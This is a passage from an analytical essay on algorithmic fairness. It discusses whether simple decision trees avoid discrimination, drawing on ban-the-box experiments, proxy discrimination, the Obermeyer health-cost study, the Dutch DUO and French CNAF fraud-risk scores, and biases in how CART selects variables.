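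In the essay example, that third rule must use group membership. Moving strong essays up the queue without regard to group brings in five people from A for every two from D, so no group-blind rule can raise both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan deliberately allow rules to use group membership. They say their better rules use it mainly to repair harm done by simplification. They add that D might consist of people from poor areas or weak schools, whom colleges often legally favour, and that lawmakers should know what is lost by banning a variable.

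These are good reasons in college admissions, but they help much less in US lending, where a bank generally can't give black applicants or women priority because of their race or sex. If the law limits the bank to group-blind rules, the bank may face a trade-off like the one between the first and fourth rows, and the theorem does not guarantee a way to avoid it.

Conclusions about complex models also depend on how fairness is measured. Agarwal (2021) objects in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* that even a perfectly accurate classifier can look unfair under the equity measure. Agarwal instead counts errors, giving those that hurt D (rejecting its good applicants and accepting bad ones from A) at least as much weight as the opposite errors. Agarwal proves that for any rule that ignores group membership and groups unequal people together, another rule is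 both more accurate and fairer in this sense. The proof doesn't need the disadvantage condition, but the better rule still uses group membership, because it again singles out some of D's best people.

In the essay example, however, the ordinary accurate model beats the one-cell rule on Agarwal's measure. Drawing lots rejects 10 of D's 20 strong applicants and admits 25 of A's weak ones. Ranking by essay rejects no strong applicants and admits only about 12 weak ones from A. Agarwal's measure is the same as accuracy when all errors have equal weight, so the more accurate model would be expected to do better in that case.

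### Ban the box: what employers did when they lost a fact

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a hiring experiment as a real example of their second theorem. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms but let them check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. Each pair of applications had one distinctly black name and one distinctly white name, and about half the applicants, chosen at random, had a minor felony conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 63 per cent more likely to call back applicants without a conviction.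 White applicants to these employers received 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43 per cent more after it.

Something else might have changed between the two rounds, such as the season. Nearly two-thirds of the applications in the first round went to employers that didn't ask about records, so Agan and Starr could use such employers as a comparison. In their working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), the white advantage grew from 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points at employers that removed the question and fell from 2.7 to 2.2 points at the others. The gap therefore grew by about 3.7 points more at the employers that removed the question, when the average callback rate was about 12 per cent. The estimate is only just statistically significant, with p-values of around 0.04.

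The experiment is good evidence that people fall back on race when they lose a relevant fact. It is weaker evidence about fitted models, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that decision-makers use accurate averages, and these employers apparently did not. Agan and Starr cite survey data on young men without college degrees, in which 29 per cent of black men and 25 per cent of white men had a conviction. Education was a much stronger predictor, since 43 per cent of those with a GED (a certificate that replaces a high school diploma) had a conviction, against 18 per cent of those with a diploma. Yet employers gave the GED no significant weight, before or after the ban. A tree fitted to accurate records would probably have split on the GED before race. The employers could also infer race from a name, whereas a lender can at least withhold race from its model.

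Other hiring rules seem to have had similar effects. EconoFact reports that bans on credit checks reduced job-finding rates among black job-seekers by 7 to 16 per cent, while allowing drug tests raised employment among low-skilled black men by 7 to 30 per cent.

Whether ban-the-box laws reduced black men's employment is much less clear. Doleac and Hansen compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that employment among young, low-skilled black men fell by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser's *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in that study's record of the laws. After the corrections, the fall remained in one national survey, but the other, with a much larger sample, showed no detectable effect. HR Dive, a trade publication, describes a study by two University of Chicago researchers that found no significant effect on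 less-educated men of any age or race. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* reports that in public employment the laws helped people with criminal records, with no evidence that they encouraged racial stereotyping.

These results can fit with the callback experiment, because a callback doesn't always lead to a job and because, as Agan and Starr note, a ban could help black men who have records while hurting those who don't. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) suggest that employers may respond to a ban by relying more on other criteria correlated with criminal history, which is close to what the second theorem predicts.

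The law professor Noah Zatz argues in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part I* that the laws are not at fault, even if the social science is right. US law already forbids employers to judge applicants by racial generalisations, including accurate ones, so enforcing that law is an alternative to restoring the question. Agan and Starr warn that the ban on such generalisations is notoriously hard to enforce.

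### What the theorems assume

Advocates of transparent models can reply that simplicity is only one route to a readable model, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan say. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, likewise treat simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability. A scorecard or an explainable boosting machine adds up contributions and doesn't sort people into cubes. If each of three facts earns one point, people with two points can have any of three combinations of facts, and no single set of fixed answers describes them all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to weighted sums, and Agarwal says linear classifiers fall outside the framework.

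This reply only partly succeeds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a more general version of the first theorem, which covers every group-blind rule that mixes people of different merit and scores each cell at its true average, whatever the shape of the cells. A scorecard that reports the actual default rate for each total would qualify, but so would many black boxes. A model with forty variables still gives the same score to people who match on all forty but differ in something the lender never recorded. If it scores them at their true average, the theorem implies that it too has a better alternative. The result therefore supports using more relevant facts, but it gives no special support to models that people can't read.

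The theorems also assume that f is known. With forty yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and no lender has enough past borrowers to learn the true merit of each. CART stops splitting small groups for this reason, and a tree that kept splitting might rank new applicants less accurately. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise that simplifying can improve predictions for new cases, and they present lost equity as a further disadvantage to weigh against this. They also assume that no two combinations of features have exactly the same merit, which excludes cases like the three qualifications, where a six-leaf tree loses nothing.

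The disadvantage condition also matters. In one of their examples, A is better than D on average, at 0.182 against 0.174, but the condition fails. Among people who have the most important qualification, D averages 0.83 and A 0.72, and D is slightly ahead among people who lack it. A rule based only on this qualification then gives the decision-maker a reason to favour D, and using group membership improves both efficiency and equity. Real data may resemble either case. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of features available to a model and found that the effect on fairness depended on how the protected attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated.

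Finally, f has to measure merit without bias. Suppose D's applicants really wrote 50 strong essays, as many as A's, but the graders marked 30 of them as weak. The recorded marks are the same as in the original example, so ranking by them still gives D about 38 of the 100 places. A correct ranking would give D 50, and so would ignoring the essays, although the college would then admit weaker applicants on average.

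## The case that bias comes from the data and from proxies, whatever the model

A college that has only its graders' marks to learn from cannot correct the graders' mistakes by choosing a different kind of model. Many lawyers and human-rights campaigners think this problem is typical, and that people arguing over simple and complex models are therefore overlooking the main source of unfairness. Barocas and Selbst (2016) give the best-known version of this argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. They write that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that the data often reflect the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or the effects of wider inequality.

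In US employment law, an employer can often defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it predicts performance at work. Data mining searches for predictive patterns, so this defence would nearly always be available, even for patterns that exist only because of past discrimination.

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) lists the five routes to unintended discrimination that Barocas and Selbst identify: the choice of what to predict, the labels on past cases, how an organisation collects those cases, the choice of which facts to use, and proxies. A college that ignores essays chooses its facts badly, which is Kleinberg and Mullainathan's complaint about simple rules. The other four routes can lead to discrimination in both a four-question tree and a boosted model.

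### How a proxy takes over from a deleted variable

US law forbids lenders to refuse loans because of marital status. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a hypothetical bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank can't use divorce as a factor, but it knows who has changed their surname and how many joint accounts each customer has. In the example, these facts predict default only because they are associated with divorce.

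Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 200 are divorced. A fifth of the divorced borrowers defaulted, and a tenth of the others did. Within each group, borrowers who had changed their surname defaulted at the same rate as those who hadn't.

| Defaults | Divorced | Not divorced | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surname | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 28 of 180 (15.6%) |
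| Same surname | 20 of 100 (20%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 92 of 820 (11.2%) |

Among divorced borrowers a changed surname makes no difference, and the same is true of the rest. A model that includes marital status would therefore give surnames no weight. If the bank deletes marital status, the model can learn only from the last column, where a changed surname goes with a risk 4.3 percentage points higher. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for a model that is a weighted sum there is a formula for it:

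weight on the proxy after deletion = b + c × d

Here b is the proxy's own effect once the deleted variable is known, c is the effect of the deleted variable, and d is the share of people with the proxy who have the deleted trait, minus the share among people without the proxy. In the example, b is zero and c is 10 points. Of the people who changed their surname, 55.6 per cent are divorced, against 12.2 per cent of the others, so d is 0.434 and the new weight is 4.3 points. A tree behaves in much the same way, because CART would gain nothing from splitting on surname change after a split on divorce, but without marital status that split reduces the impurity.

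*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) reserves the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral fact is useful at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. Its test is to add the protected trait to the model and see whether the neutral fact still predicts the outcome. In one hypothetical example, a life insurer charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer knew applicants' genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genes. It would probably predict claims just as well after the insurer took account of race, so it isn't a proxy for race, even though the higher price falls mainly on black applicants.

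The remedy depends on why a trait predicts the outcome. If it predicts only because it stands in for something measurable, such as having a degree, a lender can record the degree and the trait no longer helps predict the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz agree with Kleinberg and Mullainathan that more facts can help here. But they think proxy discrimination by predictive programs is virtually inevitable when the trait itself predicts the outcome and no permitted fact captures the reason. In that case, they think banning the obvious proxies only leads to models built on less obvious ones.

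That prediction is about programs with a great many variables, which can combine weak clues. Suppose half the divorced borrowers and a tenth of the others also closed a joint account last year, independently of whether they changed their surname. Of the 58 people who did both, 50 are divorced, and the group's expected default rate is 18.6 per cent, close to the 20 per cent for people whom the bank knows to be divorced. With forty such clues, a program could identify divorced borrowers almost as well as if the bank had asked them. A small tree has room for only a few clues, and CART's pruning would remove the surname question in the table, because most people in both rows repay. Short rules therefore give some protection against proxies, so the choice of model does matter, but this protection fails when two or three permitted facts are closely tied to the trait.

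Prince and Schwarcz's test also requires data on the trait, which many organisations avoid collecting. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes the resulting paradox that a decision-maker must ignore protected traits to avoid treating people differently but consider them to avoid unequal results.

Even with the data, few proxies are as clear as the surname, because many, like income, are also relevant in themselves. Barocas (2019) writes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a fact must correlate with a protected trait to cause concern, or how relevant the fact must be to justify using it anyway. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes further, arguing that race and its supposed proxies partly constitute each other. If where people live and what language they speak are part of what race means in a society,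 "controlling for race" assumes a separation that may not exist.

### Biased labels and biased samples

In the 1980s, a British medical school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort the applicants, trained on its own past admission decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made those decisions had done so. A British medical journal commented that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

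The label in those records was "admitted", and the school treated it as if it meant "suitable". Any method that predicts the label well will reproduce the prejudice. With a small tree, the staff could at least have seen any question about sex that it contained.

Records can also be accurate case by case and still misrepresent the population. Suppose that one person in ten commits an offence in each of two districts, but the police detect 60 per cent of offenders in one and 30 per cent in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. The records show offending rates of 6 and 3 per cent. A one-question tree that splits on district would be easy to read and would match the records, but it would wrongly rate people in the first district as twice as likely to offend. If the police then move more patrols to the first district, the gap in the records will grow. To detect the error, a reader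 of the tree would also need to know how the police allocate their patrols.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Someone also has to choose what the model predicts. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that wants "good" employees and defines them as people who are rarely late. If immigrants tend to live further from work and have more trouble with traffic and trains, the definition counts against them however well they do the job.

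The most influential example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The study used data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them black and 43,539 white.

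The program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Sicker people usually need more care, but health systems spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

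*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. An auditor who compared predicted cost with actual cost would have found nothing wrong. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, costs $6,000. A program that predicts both figures perfectly and offers help to patients predicted to cost more than $7,000 will leave out the second patient.

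A short tree fitted to the same target would probably have done no better. Past spending tends to be a strong predictor of future spending, so CART would probably split on it first, and the patient with unmet needs would end up in the low-cost branch. A tree restricted to medical facts, such as the number of chronic conditions, would rank the two patients equally even if it were fitted to cost, because none of its inputs would distinguish them. The choice of inputs protects the patient in that case, and a complex model with the same inputs would also rank the two equally.

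A person can find out what a model predicts without reading the model itself. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. The correction did not change the type of model. The paper also notes that their findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The size of the disparity could well differ elsewhere, but the same mistake is possible wherever people with equal needs receive unequal care.

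### Three questions about Dutch students

The Obermeyer case involved a commercial program, which leaves open whether a simple enough rule would avoid such trouble. A Dutch agency used a simple rule for more than a decade.

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, worth some €200 a month more. Some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, gave grant-holders a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out how it worked:

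risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points came from a table based on the student's age and distance from the parents' address, with younger students and those living nearer generally getting more points. The adjustment added at most 30 points, depending on official records of the student's age and how long the student had lived away from home. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO regarded 60 or more as high risk.

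Suppose two students are the same age and live equally far from their parents, and the table gives each of them 55 points before adjusting for education. The university student then scores 44, which is average risk, while the student at the lowest level of vocational training scores 66, which is high risk. Anyone with the tables could work this out by hand, and the rule does not mention nationality, birthplace or ethnicity.

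Holstege and colleagues had DUO's data on 248,649 students from 2014. They excluded 34,050 whose risk was unknown, often because the distance was missing. They then ran a program that grouped similar students into clusters to find differences in how often DUO rated them high-risk, without using any information about their backgrounds. Using aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, they then estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

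| Cluster (2014) | Students | Rated high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In the 2019 data, which covered fewer students because the grant rules had changed, the program found two clusters. DUO had rated 46 per cent of the students in one cluster high-risk, and an estimated 36 per cent of that cluster had a non-European background. In the other cluster, the figures were 17 and 14 per cent.

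These figures are for clusters, not for the two groups of students. If background made no difference within a cluster, the 2014 figures would imply that DUO rated about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background high-risk, against 18 per cent of the rest. The real gap was larger. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, students with a non-European background were twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as students of Dutch descent, partly because they tend to live closer to their parents after moving out. Education and distance both widened the gap, but age by itself probably narrowed it, since students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background and the rule gave more points to younger students.

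Once students had a risk score, DUO's staff looked at social media and at who else lived at the address, and chose whom to visit. They selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as the rest. If they had picked at random from the students rated high-risk, the gap would have stayed at about two to one, so most of it must have arisen after the rating. Even among students rated low-risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be selected. Statistics Netherlands cautioned that this doesn't prove prejudice among the staff, because their instructions could have had the same effect. For example, DUO excluded student housing from home visits. Staff also treated living with a brother or an aunt as a sign of risk, although the law allows students who do so to claim the larger grant, as DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate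 in fraud probes* (2024) reports.

DUO scored more than 350,000 students. Officials visited almost 27,000 and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the news website Investico reported on 376 cases handled by 32 lawyers. Of these, 97 per cent involved students from ethnic minorities, though students who hire lawyers may not be typical of those accused. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped DUO from using the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC, which concluded in March 2024 that DUO had discriminated indirectly. The government apologised that year and announced a €61 million compensation plan. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had also broken European data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

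It is harder to say whether this was proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. A student registered at an address near their parents' home could easily still live with their parents, so distance might predict misuse equally well among students of Dutch descent. Testing this would require data on each student's background and reliable evidence of who misused the grant, and Holstege and colleagues had neither. Outcomes existed for only 3,179 students, all of whom DUO had reviewed, and DUO could withdraw a grant after little more than a few talks with neighbours. It lost one in four of the court cases that students brought.

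European law doesn't require an answer to that question. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless whoever uses it can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO couldn't show this. The data protection authority found that DUO's risk factors rested on "experience and common sense".

The DUO case is weaker evidence against decision trees because DUO's rule reflected what its investigators believed, whereas CART keeps a question only if it improves predictions on past cases. But fitting a tree would have been an improvement only with good data. If DUO had used its own fraud findings, it would have had the same problem as with the more heavily patrolled district, because those findings came from students whom the score and the staff had already singled out.

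### Why the rule lasted more than ten years

Holstege and colleagues write that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. That may be too generous to DUO, since Erasmus Magazine has run the headline "DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling". Whether or not DUO noticed, nobody stopped the rule, even though it fits on a page or two.

One reason is that nobody could easily measure the effect. DUO had no figures on students' migration background, and European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Until Statistics Netherlands supplied figures in 2024, investigators had to work from surnames and personal assessments. Another reason is the lack of proper evaluation. To justify the rule, DUO would have needed to check a random sample of students and compare the results with their scores. It based the rule on experience and common sense, which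 suggests that it had no such evidence. Holstege and colleagues also blame weak enforcement and a lack of awareness among public bodies. They quote the head of the data protection authority, who said that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the Dutch government.

Defenders of transparency reply that a readable rule isn't transparent if the people it affects can't see it. Rudin's definition supports them, because it counts secret models as black boxes however simple they are. On this view, DUO's score was a black box, like COMPAS. Holstege and colleagues print the weights but don't mention DUO publishing them while the rule was in use, and the scandal came to light through lawyers' case files, not through anyone reading the formula.

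The reply is fair as far as students are concerned. A vocational student who saw the formula could have asked why her course multiplied her score by 1.2, and DUO would have had no good answer. But DUO's own officials could always read every line of the formula, and that did not lead them to stop using it. Publishing it would not have directly revealed the ethnic disparity either, because the formula does not show who studies what or who lives near their parents. An outsider might have suspected the disparity, but confirming it took population data.

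A French case shows some of what disclosure can achieve. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes a score that CNAF, the national family benefits agency, has used since 2010 to look for overpayments. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained versions of the source code, which showed that having a low income, being unemployed, living in a deprived neighbourhood or working while disabled raised a person's score. In October 2024 the group, Amnesty and others asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system. CNAF published its current code in January 2026.

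Access to the code let outsiders identify the criteria they objected to and challenge them in court, which DUO's students could not do for a decade. But the French criteria refer openly to poverty and disability, so their significance is more obvious than that of "vocational education". The complainants also relied on an internal CNAF study from 2025, obtained separately, that acknowledged discriminatory effects. Disclosure did not end the practice, since CNAF still had a scoring algorithm to publish more than two years after the first code came out. Together, the Dutch and French cases suggest that publishing a rule makes it possible to challenge, but that measuring its effect on different groups requires data that the agency or the statistics office usually holds.

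### Amnesty's case against profiling itself

Amnesty, which is a party to the French case, goes further. In its June 2026 report, it calls on governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, whether the profile is a machine-learning model or a short list of rules, and even if a person makes the final decision. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating, from the behaviour of people with similar characteristics, how likely someone is to break a rule. Checks based on facts about the individual would remain legal, so a tax office could still query a return that doesn't match the employer's figures.

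Amnesty's report draws on 133 academic publications and argues that better models cannot solve the problem. Governments have no reliable record of who commits fraud, so they train models on substitutes such as mistakes in benefit claims, many of them innocent. Deleting ethnicity and postcode doesn't help much, because spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments also reflect inequality. Extra checks on one group then uncover more violations in that group, which seems to confirm the profile. The report also covers hand-written rules because they have done similar damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used rigid automated rules and no AI, wrongly accused about 400,000 benefit claimants of misreporting their income.

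Amnesty's claim that such predictions don't work is too sweeping. Amnesty itself cites a finding of "reasonable performance" for VioGén, the Spanish police's questionnaire for predicting repeat domestic violence. But a profile can work and still be objectionable. Suppose 500 of 10,000 students misuse a grant, and an agency can visit 1,000. Random visits would find 50 who misuse it and disturb 950 honest students. Now suppose a profile picks out 2,000 students, of whom 10 per cent misuse the grant, against 3.75 per cent of the others. Visiting 1,000 of those 2,000 would find 100, twice as many, but would still disturb 900 honest students. Random visits would give every honest student a one-in-ten chance of being visited, whereas the profile would give honest students who fit it a one-in-two chance and everyone else no chance.

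An agency that cares mainly about recovering money will find this profiling acceptable. To catch 100 people, it would disturb 900 honest students, compared with 1,900 if visits were random. Amnesty thinks that doubling the detection rate cannot justify treating people as suspects because they resemble others, especially when those who fit the profile are disproportionately from minorities. A more accurate model would reduce the number of honest people visited, and a readable one would let them see why they fit the profile, but Amnesty's objection would still apply to both.

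The objection has less force in medicine and lending. A hospital programme with limited places has to choose among patients, and a lender has to judge who is likely to repay. Amnesty doesn't propose to ban prediction in either field. In Obermeyer's case, the patients who lost out didn't object to being compared with others, but they needed the programme to compare how ill they were instead of how much their care had cost.

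## Whether a decision tree leaves out variables that carry no information

In lending and medicine, where some prediction is unavoidable, replacing a black box with a small decision tree would remove at least some unfairness if the tree reliably left out variables that carry no information. Whether it does depends mainly on why a variable is misleadingly linked to the outcome. CART leaves out most variables that are linked to the outcome only by chance, but not those that are linked to it because the records are wrong.

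### How large an accidental gain can be

A useless variable nearly always seems to help a little by chance, as gender did in the earlier example, where its gain was 0.0008. For a yes-or-no variable, the gain, or reduction in Gini impurity, equals the group's impurity times χ²/n, where n is the number of people in the group and χ² is the standard statistic for testing whether two variables are related. For a useless variable, χ² averages about 1, so with 100 borrowers and an impurity of 0.42, the average accidental gain is about 0.0042, far below the 0.12 from missed payments.

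Accidental gains are larger further down the tree, where the groups are smaller. In a group of 20 people with the same default rate, the average accidental gain is 0.021. But CART picks the question with the largest gain, and the best of 20 independent useless variables will typically gain about 0.09 in a group of that size. That is three-quarters of the gain from missed payments among all 100 borrowers. Significance tests have the same problem. If 20 independent useless variables are tested at the 5 per cent level, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

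Limits on depth and group size stop CART from splitting the smallest groups, and pruning removes most of the remaining splits that arise by chance, as it did with the random lights in Therneau and Atkinson's faulty digital display. That case was easy because every light, informative or random, was either on or off, so CART could split each one in only one way. Variables in actual data differ in how many ways CART can split them.

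### Why postcode has an advantage over gender

CART compares variables by their best splits, and some variables have far more splits to offer. There is only one way to split a variable with two categories. With m unordered categories there are 2^(m−1) − 1 ways, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. Zhao and Nie (2021), in *Splitting Choice and Computational Complexity Analysis of Decision Trees*, give a formula for the consequence. If each split of a useless variable has a probability p of looking informative, the chance that at least one of r splits does is 1 − (1 − p)^r. At p = 0.05, that is 5 per cent for a variable with two categories and 30 per cent for one with four. (The formula treats the splits as independent, which they aren't, so it exaggerates somewhat.)

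CART generally favors variables with more possible splits, and Loh and Shih (1997) warned in *Split Selection Methods for Classification Trees* that people should interpret such trees with caution for this reason. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured the effect in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 120 cases with a random outcome and five useless variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair method would pick each variable equally often, but over 1,000 repetitions rpart picked some far more often than others.

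When CART splits on a variable that carries no information, that variable is more likely to be postcode, occupation or employer than gender. A split on postcode can penalise people for living in a district that had a bad year by chance. Postcode is also one of the most common proxies for race.

Missing answers create a similar bias. Using entropy, a measure of impurity similar to Gini's, Zhao and Nie calculate that for a useless variable and an outcome that occurs half the time, the average accidental gain is about 5/(8N), where N is the number of people whose answer is known. If only 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers answered an optional question, and the question is useless, its average accidental gain is ten times what it would have been with complete answers. Missing answers have the opposite effect on informative variables, making CART less likely to choose them.

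Pruning doesn't correct a decision tree's bias in choosing variables. It can remove a branch, but it can't replace postcode with the payment record in a question higher up the tree. In *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004) therefore distinguish this bias from overfitting, and say that pruning solves only the overfitting.

Their own method, the conditional inference tree, separates two decisions that CART makes together. It first tests whether each variable is related to the outcome and picks the one with the smallest p-value. It then looks for the best place to split that variable. The p-value already accounts for the number of categories, so postcode gains no advantage from having many. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis explain in *ctree*, a guide to their software, that the program can also adjust each p-value for the number of variables, m, by replacing P with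 1 − (1 − P)^m. With 20 variables, the smallest p-value must then be below about 0.0026 instead of 0.05, and if all 20 are useless, the chance of any split at the start falls from 64 per cent to 5 per cent. The tree stops growing when no variable passes the test. In the guide's demonstration, with 150 cases, one informative variable and one random one, the tree splits on the informative variable and then stops.

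In Strobl and colleagues' test, these trees chose all five useless variables about equally often. Loh and Shih's program, QUEST, also has negligible bias in choosing variables. The claim that trees leave out useless variables is therefore much more likely to hold for these methods than for CART, the method most people mean by "decision tree". However, a strict test also throws out weak but real signals when there are few records.

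### Variables that hide behind other variables

A tree can also leave out a variable that is informative. Suppose that 40 of 100 borrowers live in the eastern district and 23 of them defaulted, compared with 7 of the other 60. Splitting by district then gains 0.10, a little less than the 0.12 from missed payments. If most of the people who missed payments also live in the east, district adds little once CART has split by missed payments. The tree then leaves district out, an effect statisticians call masking, and a reader may conclude that where people live carries no information about default.

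Changing one borrower in 100 reverses the result. If a defaulter who had missed a payment and lived outside the east is replaced with one who had a clean record and lived in the east, the gain from splitting on missed payments becomes 0.107 and the gain from splitting on district becomes 0.113. The lender then publishes a tree that splits on district first.

This is an extreme case, but instability is a familiar weakness of trees. *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology* (Marshall, 2001) notes that trees grown on parts of a sample may differ in structure from the tree grown on all of it, so the researcher must choose among many trees. One solution is to look at all of them, and Rudin points out that programs can now list every small tree in the Rashomon set. If none of them uses gender, the lender has much better evidence that gender is unnecessary than a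 single tree can give. If half of them use it, getting a tree without it is a matter of luck or choice.

Masked variables can still affect decisions. When an applicant's value for a variable is missing, a tree program can use a surrogate split, which divides people in roughly the same way using another variable. In the example, district would be an obvious surrogate for missed payments. District might not appear in the printed tree, but it would determine the result for applicants whose payment records the lender couldn't obtain. Anyone checking a tree should therefore examine its surrogate splits as well.

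CART can also miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose that salaried borrowers default only on variable-rate loans, self-employed borrowers default only on fixed-rate loans, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either variable alone produces two groups that each have a 50% default rate, so neither variable improves the first split, although the two together predict default perfectly. Loh (2009), in *Improving the Precision of Classification Trees*, lists this among the reasons why trees may contain many irrelevant variables or too few important ones.

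A condition can appear in a decision tree without affecting the decision. Marshall describes a published tree for finding people at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. One path leads to "high risk" for people who are over 45, not obese, and have high blood pressure. Another leads to "high risk" for everyone over 45 who is obese. So anyone over 45 with high blood pressure is classified as high risk, obese or not, but a reader who saw only the first path would think that not being obese counts against them. A woman who is refused a loan and finds "female" on her path through the lender's tree should therefore check whether a man with the same answers would also be refused.

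### When the link exists only in the records

Now suppose that men and women default equally often, but the bank's staff tend to let men off informally and leave their defaults out of the records. Among 100 borrowers, 20 men and 20 women really defaulted, but the records show only half of the men's defaults:

| Recorded defaults | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
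| Missed no payments | 5 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| All borrowers | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

At the top of the tree, splitting by gender gains 0.02 and splitting by missed payments gains 0.12, so the tree splits by missed payments first. Among the 40 people who missed a payment, splitting by gender then gains 0.045. This second split also changes the predictions, because most of the women in that group have a recorded default and most of the men don't. The tree refuses the women and approves the men, and its error rate on the records falls from 22 to 20 per cent. In reality, 15 of the 20 men who missed a payment defaulted, the same number as among the women.

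With only 100 borrowers, the tree might not keep this split. The standard error of the error rate is about 4 points, so the one-standard-error rule for pruning would drop gender. A conditional inference tree would probably drop it too, since the p-value in the group of 40 is about 0.05 before any adjustment for the number of variables. But if the bank has 10,000 borrowers in the same proportions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the p-value is practically zero, so both methods will use gender.

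The average gain from noise at the top of the tree shrinks from 0.0042 with 100 borrowers to 0.00004 with 10,000, while the gain from the biased records stays at 0.02. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore makes a tree more likely to leave out noise, but also more likely to reproduce the staff's favouritism. No splitting rule that uses only these records can do better, because the records would look the same if women really did default twice as often.

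Someone can instead choose a protected attribute, such as gender, and have the program penalize questions that reveal it. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018) do this in *Fair Forests* by scoring each question on how much it reveals about the outcome minus how much it reveals about the protected attribute. They rescale both kinds of impurity to run from 0 to 1. In the bank's records, splitting by gender would score 0.04 for predicting default minus 1 for revealing gender completely, or −0.96. Splitting by missed payments would score 0.24, with nothing subtracted, because missed payments are equally common among the bank's men and women.

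The penalty also doesn't distinguish biased links from real ones. Raff and colleagues tried it on records of 45,222 people, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year and treating gender as protected. Their penalised forest made much less use of education and capital gains because these were too closely correlated with gender in those records. Accuracy fell from 85 to 75 per cent, and the forest's predictions showed no differences between men and women or between people with similar records, which suggests it gave virtually everyone the same answer. Deciding how much of a link to remove requires knowledge from outside the data, such as how the bank's staff recorded defaults.

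### Whether black boxes ignore useless columns too

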